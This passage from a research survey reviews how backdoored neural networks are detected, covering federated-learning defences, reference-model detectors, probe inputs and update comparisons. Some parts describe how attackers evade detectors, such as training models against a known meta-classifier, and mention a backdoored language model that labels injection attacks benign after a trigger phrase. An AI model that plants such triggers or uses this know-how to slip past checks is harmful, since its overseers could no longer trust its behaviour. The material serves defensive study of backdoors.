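With one to five malicious participants out of 16, Argus rejected 81% to 84% of the malicious models in each run. It can still remove an attacker when it misses some of their models, because it permanently excludes a neighbour after repeated rejections. Biswas and colleagues calculate that an attacker whose models go unnoticed 20% of the time has less than a 0.01% chance of still being included after 50 rounds. This assumes that errors are independent between rounds, but the chance stays below 1% even with the correlations they measured.

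Detection became unreliable when half the participants were malicious. In a fully connected network of eight participants, four of them malicious, Argus rejected only 16.4% of malicious models, and the attack success rate was 26%. Biswas and colleagues had required three confirmations of each alarm so that malicious participants couldn't easily frame an honest one. But each malicious participant had only four honest neighbours, so when one honest neighbour raised an alarm, the other three all had to confirm it.

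The trigger search also made training rounds 3.7 to 9 times slower on the two larger datasets. It looks for small patches, so, unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues, it doesn't cover triggers that are ordinary features of an image.

### Honest majorities in small samples

Many of these methods assume that honest participants are a majority, but the majority has to exist among the models under comparison. Federated systems often select a random subset of participants in each round, and a small subset can contain mostly malicious participants even if the population doesn't. For a large population, the chances of this are:

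| Malicious share of the population | 5 selected | 11 selected | 51 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 16% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 7% |
| 45% | 41% | 37% | 24% |

These chances are for a single round. Over 100 rounds, if 20% of the population is malicious and the server selects 11 participants each time, the chance of at least one malicious majority is 69%. If 30% is malicious, at least one such majority is almost certain. Selecting more participants lowers the chance greatly when the malicious share is well below half, but much less when it is 45%.

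*Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 45% of participants were malicious. But they outnumbered honest participants in many rounds, and the attack success rate jumped in those rounds. In most cases, attacks eventually succeeded 100% of the time against the earlier defences tested.

A short period of poisoning can have lasting effects. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, an attacker stopped poisoning an undefended network after 100 rounds. The attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, then rose quickly when the attacker resumed.

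A participant's neighbours in a decentralised network are also a small sample. If four of 16 participants are malicious, every participant has three neighbours and positions are random, a malicious participant has about an 8% chance of having exactly one honest neighbour. No other honest participant can then confirm that neighbour's suspicions. When Biswas and colleagues created this situation, the attack success rate was 15.8% for the honest neighbour and 5.4% on average. They also placed two attackers side by side in a ring, where each participant has two neighbours. The attack success rate reached 48.5% for the honest participants next to the attackers but averaged 5.7% for the rest.

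To avoid relying on a majority, Ali and colleagues give the server a small set of clean examples, typically 50. The server first sorts the submitted models into two groups. It then alters the examples to cause misclassification and tests every model on them. Backdoored models tend to put the altered examples in the attacker's target class with unusually high confidence. The server uses these signs to decide which group to trust, regardless of its size. It also records each participant's behaviour over time. The method mostly outperformed the earlier defences, with an accuracy loss of at most 5%. It also worked with images from an unrelated dataset, so the server doesn't necessarily need examples from the task itself.

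## Experiments with reference models: how many and how varied

With reference models, the tester doesn't have to assume that most of the suspects are clean. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained 4,096 reference models, half clean and half backdoored, and then trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart. Later methods need far fewer reference models, in one case only one, mostly because they record something different about each model.

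### Learning from thousands of models

With MNTD, the tester can send inputs to the suspect model and read its class scores, but can't see its weights. The tester also needs a small clean dataset for the model's task. In the main experiments, the tester had 2% of the original training data and the attacker had a separate 50%.

The tester trained 2,048 clean reference models, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, the tester drew a random trigger and used it to change some training examples from *x* to

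*x*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ ((1 − α)*t* + α*x*),

where *m* and *t* are the trigger's mask and pattern, as in the trigger search described earlier, and α is its transparency. An α of 0 pastes the trigger over the original, and a higher α makes it fainter. The target class and the share of poisoned examples, from 5% to 50%, were also random.

If every backdoored reference model responded to a yellow square, the detector might learn to recognise only the effect of yellow squares and miss other triggers. With 2,048 different triggers, it has to rely on something the backdoors have in common. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar sampling strategy to build a varied pool of 288 models, but for evaluating a detector rather than training one.

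Each reference model then answers ten queries. In a task with ten classes, each answer has ten scores, so the tester gets 100 numbers per model. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from these numbers whether a model is backdoored. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours, after which the tester could judge a suspect model in 2.6 milliseconds.

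The average AUROC was 0.97 across nine combinations of dataset and attack, with data that included images, speech, electricity consumption and film reviews. The lowest was 0.89, for film reviews.

Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class version, which learns from clean reference models alone and flags any suspect that doesn't resemble them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.9998 in one of the electricity tests to 0.5 or less for film reviews and one of the digit tests. They don't explain this variation. One possible cause is that the clean reference models were worse classifiers than the suspects, because they had less training data. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for clean suspects. A detector trained only on weak clean models may flag a well-trained clean model as readily as a backdoored one. The full version also learns from backdoored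 models trained on the same small dataset, so it can discount the effects of having little data.

An attacker who obtains the meta-classifier and its queries can train a backdoored model to pass the test, which always worked in the experiments. To counter this, the tester can give the meta-classifier new random weights, keep them fixed and secret, and tune only the queries. Attackers then had to train against a meta-classifier with different random weights, and the AUROC for detecting their models averaged 0.89. The tester can reuse the same reference models, which take nearly all of the preparation time to produce.

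### How many reference models are enough

MNTD already gave good results on digits and CIFAR-10 with 128 clean and 128 backdoored reference models, and its AUROC kept rising as the pool grew.

Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, record images instead of answers. They start from a random image and adjust its pixels to maximize the model's score for a class, then repeat the process to minimize the score. The resulting images for all classes form the model's signature. A trigger can leave traces in these images because adding it is an easy way to lower the scores of the classes it steers the model away from. A large image classifier then learns to distinguish the signatures of clean and backdoored models.

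The experiments on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, used pools of 1,000 reference models, half of them backdoored. Using only 250 models made little difference, especially if each was trained on at least 8% of the data. Using 100 could reduce performance.

In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about 20 reference models were enough for their method, BProm. BProm gives each model a second task without changing the model's weights. The tester shrinks images from an unrelated dataset, surrounds them with a border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border until the model classifies the images as well as it can. Poisoning distorts the boundaries between a model's classes, so a backdoored model should adapt less well to the new task. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to recognise backdoored models from their scores on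 the second task.

The table shows the AUROC for a faint trigger blended into the whole image and for a variant designed to evade detection. Half of the reference models in each row were backdoored.

| Reference models | CIFAR-10, blended | CIFAR-10, evasive | Traffic signs, blended | Traffic signs, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.938 | 0.789 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.874 | 0.985 | 0.854 | 0.989 |
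| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results level off at 20 models because they have already reached the maximum score, so a harder test might still show a benefit from more models. Elsewhere in the paper, the AUROC for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 is 0.607 when 5% of the training data is poisoned, but 1.000 in the main comparison, where only 0.3% is poisoned. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

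### Setting a threshold with clean models alone

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) use only clean reference models and reduce each model to one number. They take one image from each class, make 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and record the share of copies the model assigns to each class. They average each class's share over all the images and keep the largest average. With four classes and moderate noise, a clean model assigns most copies to the original image's class, so the number is close to a quarter. A backdoored model assigns some copies of every image to the target class, which raises the number.

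The tester calculates this number for every reference model and flags a suspect that scores higher than nearly all of them. Reference models trained on little data sometimes score unusually high, so the tester can discard the highest scores first. The table shows the results with the top fifth discarded. The detection rates are averages over three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The limits on false alarms follow from a formula that Xiang and colleagues prove, and the true false-alarm rate stays below them with 95% probability.

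| Clean reference models | Backdoored models detected | False-alarm limit | False-alarm limit if none discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 51% | 26% |
| 25 | 90% | 42% | 18% |
| 50 | 89% | 36% | 12% |
| 100 | 89% | 32% | 10% |

Using ten reference models instead of 100 hardly affects detection but weakens the guarantee, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the normal range. In practice, the method flagged none of the clean models on two of the datasets and 25% of them on CIFAR-10.

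The limits assume that the reference models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues found that this held on four datasets.

They also prove that the method detects any backdoor whose trigger changes the image only slightly and keeps working under noise. For random triggers of limited strength, this guarantee covered 98% of attacks on traffic-sign models and on CIFAR-10, but only 40% on Tiny ImageNet. The method can't detect WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly, because its triggers stop working when noise is added.

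### Why the numbers differ

| Method | What the tester records about each model | Reference models | What they are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 100 class scores, for ten classes | 4,096, half backdoored | Training a classifier and its queries |
| TRIGS | About 135,000 pixel statistics, for 64 × 64 images | 1,000, half backdoored | Training a large image classifier |
| BProm | Class scores on a second task | 20, half backdoored | Training a random forest |
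| CBD | One number | 50 to 100, all clean | Setting a threshold |

A classifier needs many examples to find the few useful differences among thousands of pixel statistics. CBD needs fewer because its designers worked out in advance which number a backdoor should change. It uses the reference models only to measure how much that number varies among clean models.

The saving depends on the designers being right about what a backdoor changes. BProm's pool contains only one kind of attack because its designers assume that other attacks distort a model's classes in the same way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with all-to-all backdoors, in which the target class depends on the input's original class. MNTD detected all-to-all backdoors with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on three datasets, although its pool didn't include them either.

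The number of models is also a poor measure of computing time. MNTD's 4,096 reference models for digits took 12 seconds each to train, while BProm's preparation took 4.8 hours with 20 ResNet-18 reference models on a newer graphics card. MNTD used about 200 times as many models but only about three times as many hours. Huang and colleagues compare the two methods and say that MNTD needs 256 models, but the MNTD scores they quote match those from the experiments with 4,096.

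A pool size that works for one dataset may not work for another. Xiang and colleagues tested MNTD with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. It detected 88% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, where the suspect models had the same architecture as in the original MNTD experiments. It detected only 7% on traffic signs and 12% on house numbers, where the suspect models had other architectures.

### When the reference models don't match the suspect

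Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of backdoor that were missing from its reference pool. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Square patches, as in the pool | 0.92 |
| Apple-shaped trigger | 0.89 |
| Four other unfamiliar shapes | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| All-to-all backdoor | 0.99 |
| Backdoor added to an already trained model | 0.99 |
| Backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning | 0.93 |
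| Square patches, with reference models trained on another dataset | 0.83 |

Detection remained good on the unfamiliar backdoors, and most were easier to detect than the familiar ones. The unfamiliar shapes cover more pixels than the square patches, which may explain this. Training the reference models on a different dataset hurt detection more, even though the researchers had picked ten classes to correspond to those of CIFAR-10. With handwritten digits, where the replacement dataset was more similar, the AUROC for square patches fell only from 0.998 to 0.988.

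TRIGS also detected unfamiliar triggers well. In two of its test collections, ten trigger patterns appeared only in the reference models and ten others only in the suspects, and the best version's AUROC was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for Tiny ImageNet. But all of these triggers were small patches, so the test doesn't show whether TRIGS would detect a different kind, such as a warped image.

Unfamiliar architectures are a greater problem. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on cat-and-dog classifiers with six architectures, leaving each architecture out of the pool in turn and using it for the suspects. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. With only 16 clean and 16 backdoored suspects per architecture, each figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between architectures may be due to chance. The paper gives no result for matching architectures on this task, and the pool was smaller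 than in the main experiments, so the mismatch may not account for the whole drop from 0.97.

The TRIGS experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Hussein and colleagues tested one set of reference models on suspect models with two architectures. The detector performed very well when the architectures matched, even if the reference models were trained on only 6% of the data, compared with the attacker's 50%. The AUROC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 when the architectures differed.

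*ArcGen* (2025) reports that MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, another method that learns its probe inputs, do much worse on traffic-sign models whose architectures are missing from the pool of reference models. Models with different architectures answer the same queries differently even if their backdoors are similar. *ArcGen* addresses this by training the detector to extract similar features from models with similar backdoors, whatever their architecture.

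BProm may be less sensitive to architecture because it first adapts every model to the same second task. With ResNet-18 reference models and MobileNetV2 suspect models, its AUROC was 1.000 for all three attacks tested. But the choice of second task can matter. When Huang and colleagues tested traffic-sign models with house numbers as the second task, the AUROC for WaNet was 0.5, no better than guessing.

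Reference models trained on too little data can also distort a threshold. Xiang and colleagues reduced the training data for CBD's reference models to 100 images per class. The weaker reference models scored higher, which raised the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for square triggers fell from 75% to 35%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 25% to zero. Discarding the top 40% of reference scores instead of the top 20% raised the detection rate to 60%, with 5% false alarms.

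In one test, BProm ranked the models perfectly, but its threshold misclassified some of them. When its reference models were trained on only 1% of the traffic-sign test set, the AUROC for blended triggers was 1.000 but the F1 score was 0.782.

Even a method that doesn't learn from reference models may need some to set its threshold. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which searches for triggers in models that match images with text, recommends using a small set of clean and poisoned models for this. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses 65 clean and 970 backdoored models, together with a separate configuration set, to tune the thresholds of the methods it compares with its own.

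A tester who knows the suspect's training recipe, like the mystery-shopping authority described earlier, can avoid most of these mismatches.

### Comparing an update with its predecessor

If the suspect is an update of a model the tester already trusts, the earlier version can serve as the reference. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses this approach in MIST, which checks whether an update changed the model more than harmless fine-tuning would.

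To learn what harmless fine-tuning does, the tester splits the original training data in half, trains a model on one half, and fine-tunes it on the other. The tester repeats this 15 times with different splits. Before and after each fine-tuning run, the tester runs clean test images through the model and makes a histogram of the values in a late layer for each class. The distance between a class's two histograms shows how much the model's treatment of that class has changed, so a ten-class model gives ten distances per fine-tuning run.

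The tester then measures the same distances for the real update and calculates

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where *x* is the list of distances for the real update, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the 15 clean updates. This measures how unusual the update is, taking into account that some classes vary more than others and that some tend to change together. MIST flags the update if *D*² is above the level that 99.9% of clean updates should stay below.

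That percentage assumes the distances follow a normal distribution, and 15 updates are too few to check that assumption. Fifteen is also a small number for estimating Σ, which has 55 separate entries for ten classes and 946 for the 43 classes of traffic signs. Pasini and colleagues use a standard statistical correction to make the estimate usable.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets and eight attacks. It caught 286 of 320 backdoored updates and flagged none of 40 clean ones, for an average accuracy of 0.95. They then put an additional clean update between the trusted model and the suspect without recalculating the normal range. MIST now caught 297 backdoored models but also flagged six of the 40 clean ones, and the average accuracy fell to 0.89. The additional update had probably moved all the models further from the trusted one, so more backdoored and clean models crossed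 the threshold. They suggest recalculating the normal range when new clean data becomes available.

MIST was more accurate than three earlier detectors in 24 of the 32 combinations of dataset and attack, but those detectors worked without a trusted earlier version of the model. MIST also requires the original training data.

### Relying on a single clean model

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) compares a suspect language model with one clean baseline. The paper suggests that a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily. The tester prepares examples with made-up triggers and measures each model's loss on them, which is lower when the model assigns the desired response a higher probability. The method flags the suspect if its loss is lower than the baseline's by more than a threshold τ.

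The researchers planted nine backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, then trained both it and a clean model on one more trigger. The backdoored model had a clearly lower loss at first, but the difference disappeared within the first few training steps. The initial difference was about the same whether the model had one earlier backdoor or nine.

The paper shows these results as loss curves and doesn't report how often the method detects backdoored models or flags clean ones. The nine backdoors and the additional trigger came from the same set of made-up examples, so the suspect model may have had a lower loss because it had been trained on examples in that style. Testing a model fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same style would help show whether the backdoor or the style lowered the loss.

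With only one baseline, the tester also can't tell how much clean models normally differ from one another. Suppose the tester compares a clean suspect with *N* clean reference models trained in the same way. Each of the *N* + 1 models is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the suspect has it with probability 1/(*N* + 1). If the tester flags a suspect whenever its loss is the lowest, the false-alarm rate is 50% with one reference model and 5% with 19. Requiring the suspect's loss to be lowest by some margin would reduce false alarms, but the tester needs more clean models, or an assumption about how they vary, to set the margin.

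Both methods also depend on the trusted model being clean. If the earlier version in MIST already has a backdoor and fine-tuning leaves it in place, the update may look normal. If the baseline in *BackFlush* has a backdoor, its loss should also be low, and the difference used for detection may disappear. Rachapudi and colleagues criticise other defences for depending on clean reference models, but their own detection step needs one too. Their removal step works without one and reduced the attack success rate from over 93% to under 1% in three language models.

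A larger pool is less vulnerable to this problem. If one of CBD's 100 supposedly clean reference models were backdoored, it would raise the threshold only slightly, and the tester might discard its score along with the other high scores.

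## Experiments on probe inputs: which to send and how many

A backdoored model in a test ensemble behaves like a clean one unless a probe input activates the backdoor or comes close enough to the trigger to show side effects. This is true for an ensemble of any size. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so detection depends in practice on how close a probe has to come to it.

### How close a probe has to come

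With images, a rough approximation of the trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) planted a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger in 25 classifiers, then searched for the weakest pattern that still activated each backdoor. The search found chessboards with less than a tenth of the original's strength. A pattern had to be about 12 times as strong as these chessboards to change the classifier's answers between two classes that had no backdoor.

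The backdoors also affected images that the attacker hadn't targeted. Some of the classifiers had learned to label cars as trucks when the trigger was present, and adding the trigger to images from other classes often made them label those as trucks too.

Backdoors in language models can be narrower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a language model that should recognise injection attacks in text but labels them benign after a phrase citing one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected any citation of a similar form to work. They tested 42 phrases in ten categories, including citations of other standards and other sections. The results ruled out their hypothesis and supported a narrower rule. This fits the earlier experiment, in which strings resembling the trigger mostly failed to switch a model into German.

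### The mystery-shopping test

Berta and colleagues studied semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a kind of image rather than a pattern added to an image. For example, a provider might train a classifier of animals and vehicles to label fruit and vegetables as horses. The consumer-protection authority knows the training data and recipe, but it can't repeat the training and check for an identical result, because parallel computation and rounding make exact reproduction impractical.

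The authority instead trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones. The clean models differ only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. For each backdoored model, the authority picks a class at random and adds unrelated images to it. These images came from a random category of a related dataset, CIFAR-100, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and from another ImageNet class in the experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The authority doesn't know which category the provider would use.

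To compare two models, the authority sends both the same probe inputs and records their logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The distance between the models on one probe is

1 − (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two lists of logits. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the probes. This probably works because a backdoor changes the answers to some probes much more than others.

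The suspect's score is its median distance to the clean models in the pool, so one unusual clean model has little influence. The authority flags the suspect if the score is above the threshold that maximizes Youden's J on the authority's own pool. It uses the backdoored reference models only to set this threshold.

### Five sets of probes

Berta and colleagues compared five sets of probe inputs. Three were the training images, the test images, and random pixels. A fourth, the adversarial set, consisted of test images altered in ten small steps to make a model misclassify them.

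The inverted set consists of artificial images built from the suspect itself. Ordinary inversion looks for an image that strongly activates a given class. For a backdoored "horse" class, it could produce a horse, which clean models would also recognise. The researchers therefore steer the search away from clean examples. They take a clean training image of class *y* and record its features *h*, the values in the layer just before the logits. They then look for new features *ĥ* that minimise

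γ cos(*h*, *ĥ*) − *p*(*y* | *ĥ*),

where cos is the cosine similarity and *p*(*y* | *ĥ*) is the probability that the suspect gives to class *y*. The result should be unlike the clean image but still belong to the class in the suspect's view. They set γ to 0.1, which gives the probability more weight than the dissimilarity.

Next, they adjust an image-generating network, which favours realistic images, until its output has those features and the suspect model still assigns it to class *y*. They keep only images classified with at least 50% confidence, and collect ten per class. For a model that had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. A clean model should not label such images as horses, so its outputs on them should differ greatly from the suspect's.

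The table gives J for each set. The researchers tested each of the 28 models against the other 27, so one wrong verdict lowers J by about 0.07.

| Probe set | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
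| Training | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Test images did well although none of them shows the backdoor's subject. The backdoor also affects other inputs, and many of the backdoored models tended to assign unfamiliar images unrelated to the backdoor to the attacked class. Training images may work less well because every model has learned to give the same answers to them.

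With only 28 models, a J of 1.00 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80, and a J of 0.86 with one as low as 0.58. The gap between inverted and test images could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between test images and random pixels on adversarially trained Imagenette models is larger, at ten wrong verdicts. Berta and colleagues used these same four pools to choose among 100 combinations of probe set, distance measure and averaging method, which may have inflated the results slightly.

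### Why the authority should order adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly even when someone has altered the input slightly to cause a mistake. In the table, the alterations could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Imagenette. With adversarial and test images as probes, detection became perfect on both datasets. On Imagenette, training with larger alterations, up to 8/255, brought J back down to 0.86.

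The researchers don't establish why adversarial training helps. One likely reason is that ordinary training hardly constrains how a model reacts to small changes in its input, so clean models can react very differently. Adversarial training makes their reactions more alike, which makes the difference caused by a backdoor easier to see. It also usually makes models less accurate, but that doesn't matter to an authority that orders the model only to test it.

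### Unfamiliar tasks

Berta and colleagues then applied the same distance measure to two more datasets and three more architectures. They used a new pool for each and ordinary training throughout. One dataset contained dog breeds and the other contained the faces of 100 people. The last three columns show the three new architectures on CIFAR-10.

| Probe set | Dog breeds | Faces | WideResNet | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
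|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Training | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

No set of probe inputs is best in every case. Inverted images were nearly useless on faces, where training images did best. The researchers suspect that a lack of adversarial training is the reason. The backdoor was the face of an additional person, so it's also possible that steering the search away from clean images led it away from faces altogether.

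The authority knows which of its models are backdoored, so it can try all five sets on its own pool and use the best one for the task. But picking the best of five on 28 models will make the accuracy estimate somewhat too high.

Attacking more classes made detection easier. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a backdoor, J was 1.00 with every set except random pixels.

### Other detectors, and providers that try to avoid detection

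Most existing detectors did much worse on these backdoors. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, had a J of 0.36 on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models and no better than zero on the other pools. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean. SCALE-UP, which checks whether a model's answers stay the same when brightness changes, reached at most 0.50. SODA, a detector designed for semantic backdoors, ranged from 0.07 to 0.64.

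These detectors had less information because they don't use a pool of reference models trained with the same recipe as the suspect model. ModelDiff, a model-similarity measure designed to detect model theft, did use the pool, and its J ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the pool.

Detection becomes less reliable when the provider knows the method and tries to avoid it. Berta and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which they had trained to escape detection. With reference pools of 28 models, J averaged 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images, or 84% and 70% accuracy. In the experiment without evasion, accuracy was 93% and 100%. A pool of 180 models, including some with evasive backdoors, raised J only to 0.72 and 0.48.

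Test images work at least as well as inverted images against an unsuspecting provider, but inverted images work better against one that tries to evade detection. The authority generates inverted images from the finished model, so the provider can't know them in advance. There are only 100 of them, so a small set of well-chosen probes did better here than the whole test set. Strong attempts to evade detection also hurt the provider, because they made the backdoor harder to activate.

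The researchers varied the pool from two clean and two backdoored models to 40 of each, always testing on the same 20 other models. Adding models significantly improved the best results only for the smallest pools.

The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, but the authority can reuse its pool and threshold for as long as the test task stays secret. The procedure may also raise a false alarm about a provider that only saved money by training for less time than agreed, though the customer would probably want to know about that too.

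### Universal Litmus Patterns

Inverted images have to be generated afresh for each suspect. An older approach is to prepare a few probes that work on every model. For *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained between 1,000 and 2,000 models for each dataset and architecture, half of them backdoored. As in MNTD, which dates from the same year, training adjusts the probes together with a classifier that reads the models' answers. It minimises

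Σ *L*(*h*(*f*ₙ(*Z*)), *c*ₙ) + λ*R*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the set of patterns, *f*ₙ(*Z*) is the list of class scores that model *n* gives them, *h* is the classifier, and *c*ₙ records whether the model is backdoored. *L* is the penalty for a wrong verdict, and *R* discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The researchers' explanation is that each pattern turns into a collection of many different triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to something in it.

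They compared the patterns with images of random noise, using the same kind of classifier for both. The table shows the AUROC.

| Task | 10 noise images | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG models | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet models | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
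| Tiny ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Five optimised patterns were nearly always enough, and ten added little. Sending more noise images didn't help. On handwritten digits, one noise image gave a higher AUROC (0.94) than ten did.

Noise also failed on weaker backdoors. When the ratio of poisoned to clean images in the digit models' training data was only 1%, detection fell to almost 60% with noise but stayed above 95% with five optimised patterns.

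The triggers in these tests were new to the detector but were small patches of the same size as those it had learned from. When Kolouri and colleagues changed the size, detection got worse. Patterns learned from traffic-sign models with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUROC of 0.83 on 5-by-5-pixel triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. *HaS-Nets* (2020) names this dependence on trigger size as a limitation of the method. In one of that paper's tests, which used a different attack, the method detected only one of eight backdoored models using ten patterns.

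Later researchers got weaker results even on the original models. Hussein and colleagues ran the published code on the models that Kolouri and colleagues had released, optimising ten new sets of patterns for each dataset. The AUROC averaged 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet. They don't explain the discrepancy. In the mystery-shopping experiment with evasive models, Universal Litmus Patterns had a J of 0.28. That test was hard for the method because the triggers weren't patches and the pool had only 180 models.

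### Tuning the probes to each suspect

Adapting the probes to the suspect model can reduce this dependence on familiar triggers. BProm does this by tuning a border around images from another task. Its backdoored reference models had only simple patch triggers, but Huang and colleagues found that its average AUROC across nine attacks was higher than that of every other defence they tried.

Methods that search for the trigger don't need backdoored reference models to learn their probes, but they can fail when attacks and architectures vary. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, covering 12 architectures and ten main types of attack.

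| Method | What the search starts from | Backdoored models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | Training images | 44% | 13% |
| DF-TND | Random noise | 22% | 10% |
| FreeEagle | Random noise | 38% | 12% |
| MM-BD | Random noise | 39% | 21% |
| BARBIE | Random noise | 88% | 59% |

BARBIE found most of the backdoors but also flagged most of the clean models. MM-BD had done far better on the models that Hussein and colleagues tested, with an AUROC of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet. Each of those model collections contained only one architecture and only patch triggers.

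Yu and colleagues propose a method that sends no probes. It computes statistics from the final layer's weights, and it detected 97% of backdoored models with 1% false alarms. They selected those statistics using another 1,024 models with the same kinds of attack, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar attacks. It also requires access to the weights.

### How many images a search needs

*CLIP-Inspector*, by Jindal, Anand and colleagues, gives the clearest recent figures on the number of inputs. It tests versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, that a provider has adapted to a customer's classes. For each class, it searches for one faint pattern that makes the model assign a whole set of unrelated images to that class. The pattern may change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. It flags the model if the pattern for one class works unusually well and is unusually easy to find. In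 tests on ten clean and 40 backdoored models, it missed two backdoors and raised one false alarm.

The researchers varied the number of images for one attack. On models with that attack, the recovered trigger's success rate averaged 60% with 100 images, 89% with 500 and 95% with 1,000. The rate differed greatly between tasks. With 100 images, it was 100% on ImageNet but 15% on flowers and 1% on human actions. For human actions, it rose to 53% with 500 images and 84% with 1,000.

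Some of this improvement may come from a longer search. The method normally goes through the images once, in batches of 32, and updates the pattern after each batch. That makes 32 updates with 1,000 images but only 16 with 500. When the researchers kept all 1,000 images and doubled the batch size, which also gives 16 updates, the success rate averaged 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 images. If they used a single pass in both experiments, a tester with few images might do better by going through them several times.

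The probe images don't have to come from the suspect model's task. With 1,000 images from that task, the success rate was 98.6%, only about three percentage points higher than with unrelated images.

The older study by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that far fewer images were enough. For every pair of classes, their method looks for the smallest change that moves at least 80% of the images from one class to the other. A backdoored pair should need an unusually small change. On 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a four-pixel trigger, the method detected more than 80% of the backdoors using ten clean images per class. Detection levelled off above about 25 images per class, or 250 in total. With only 25 classifiers, each one changes the detection rate by four percentage points, so exactly where it levels off is uncertain.

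Jindal and colleagues report how well the recovered trigger works, while Xiang and colleagues report how often they detect the backdoor. A trigger that works on half of the images may be enough to make one class stand out.

Both methods also examine one model at a time, so neither figure is an estimate of how many probes a test ensemble needs. But a tester could recover a trigger from one member and then send triggered images to all of them. Members with a planted backdoor should respond much more strongly than the rest, while a weakness that clean models share should show up across the ensemble.

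The voting model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many triggered images this would take if a clean member disagrees with the majority 10% of the time and none of the images belongs to the target class. If the recovered trigger works 95% of the time, about two images are enough for a gap of three standard deviations. If it works 60% of the time, the tester needs about four. At 11%, the success rate for one of the ten tasks with 100 images, the tester needs about 105, and at 1% about 12,700. It is therefore better to use images on the search first, because a good trigger needs very few probes afterwards.

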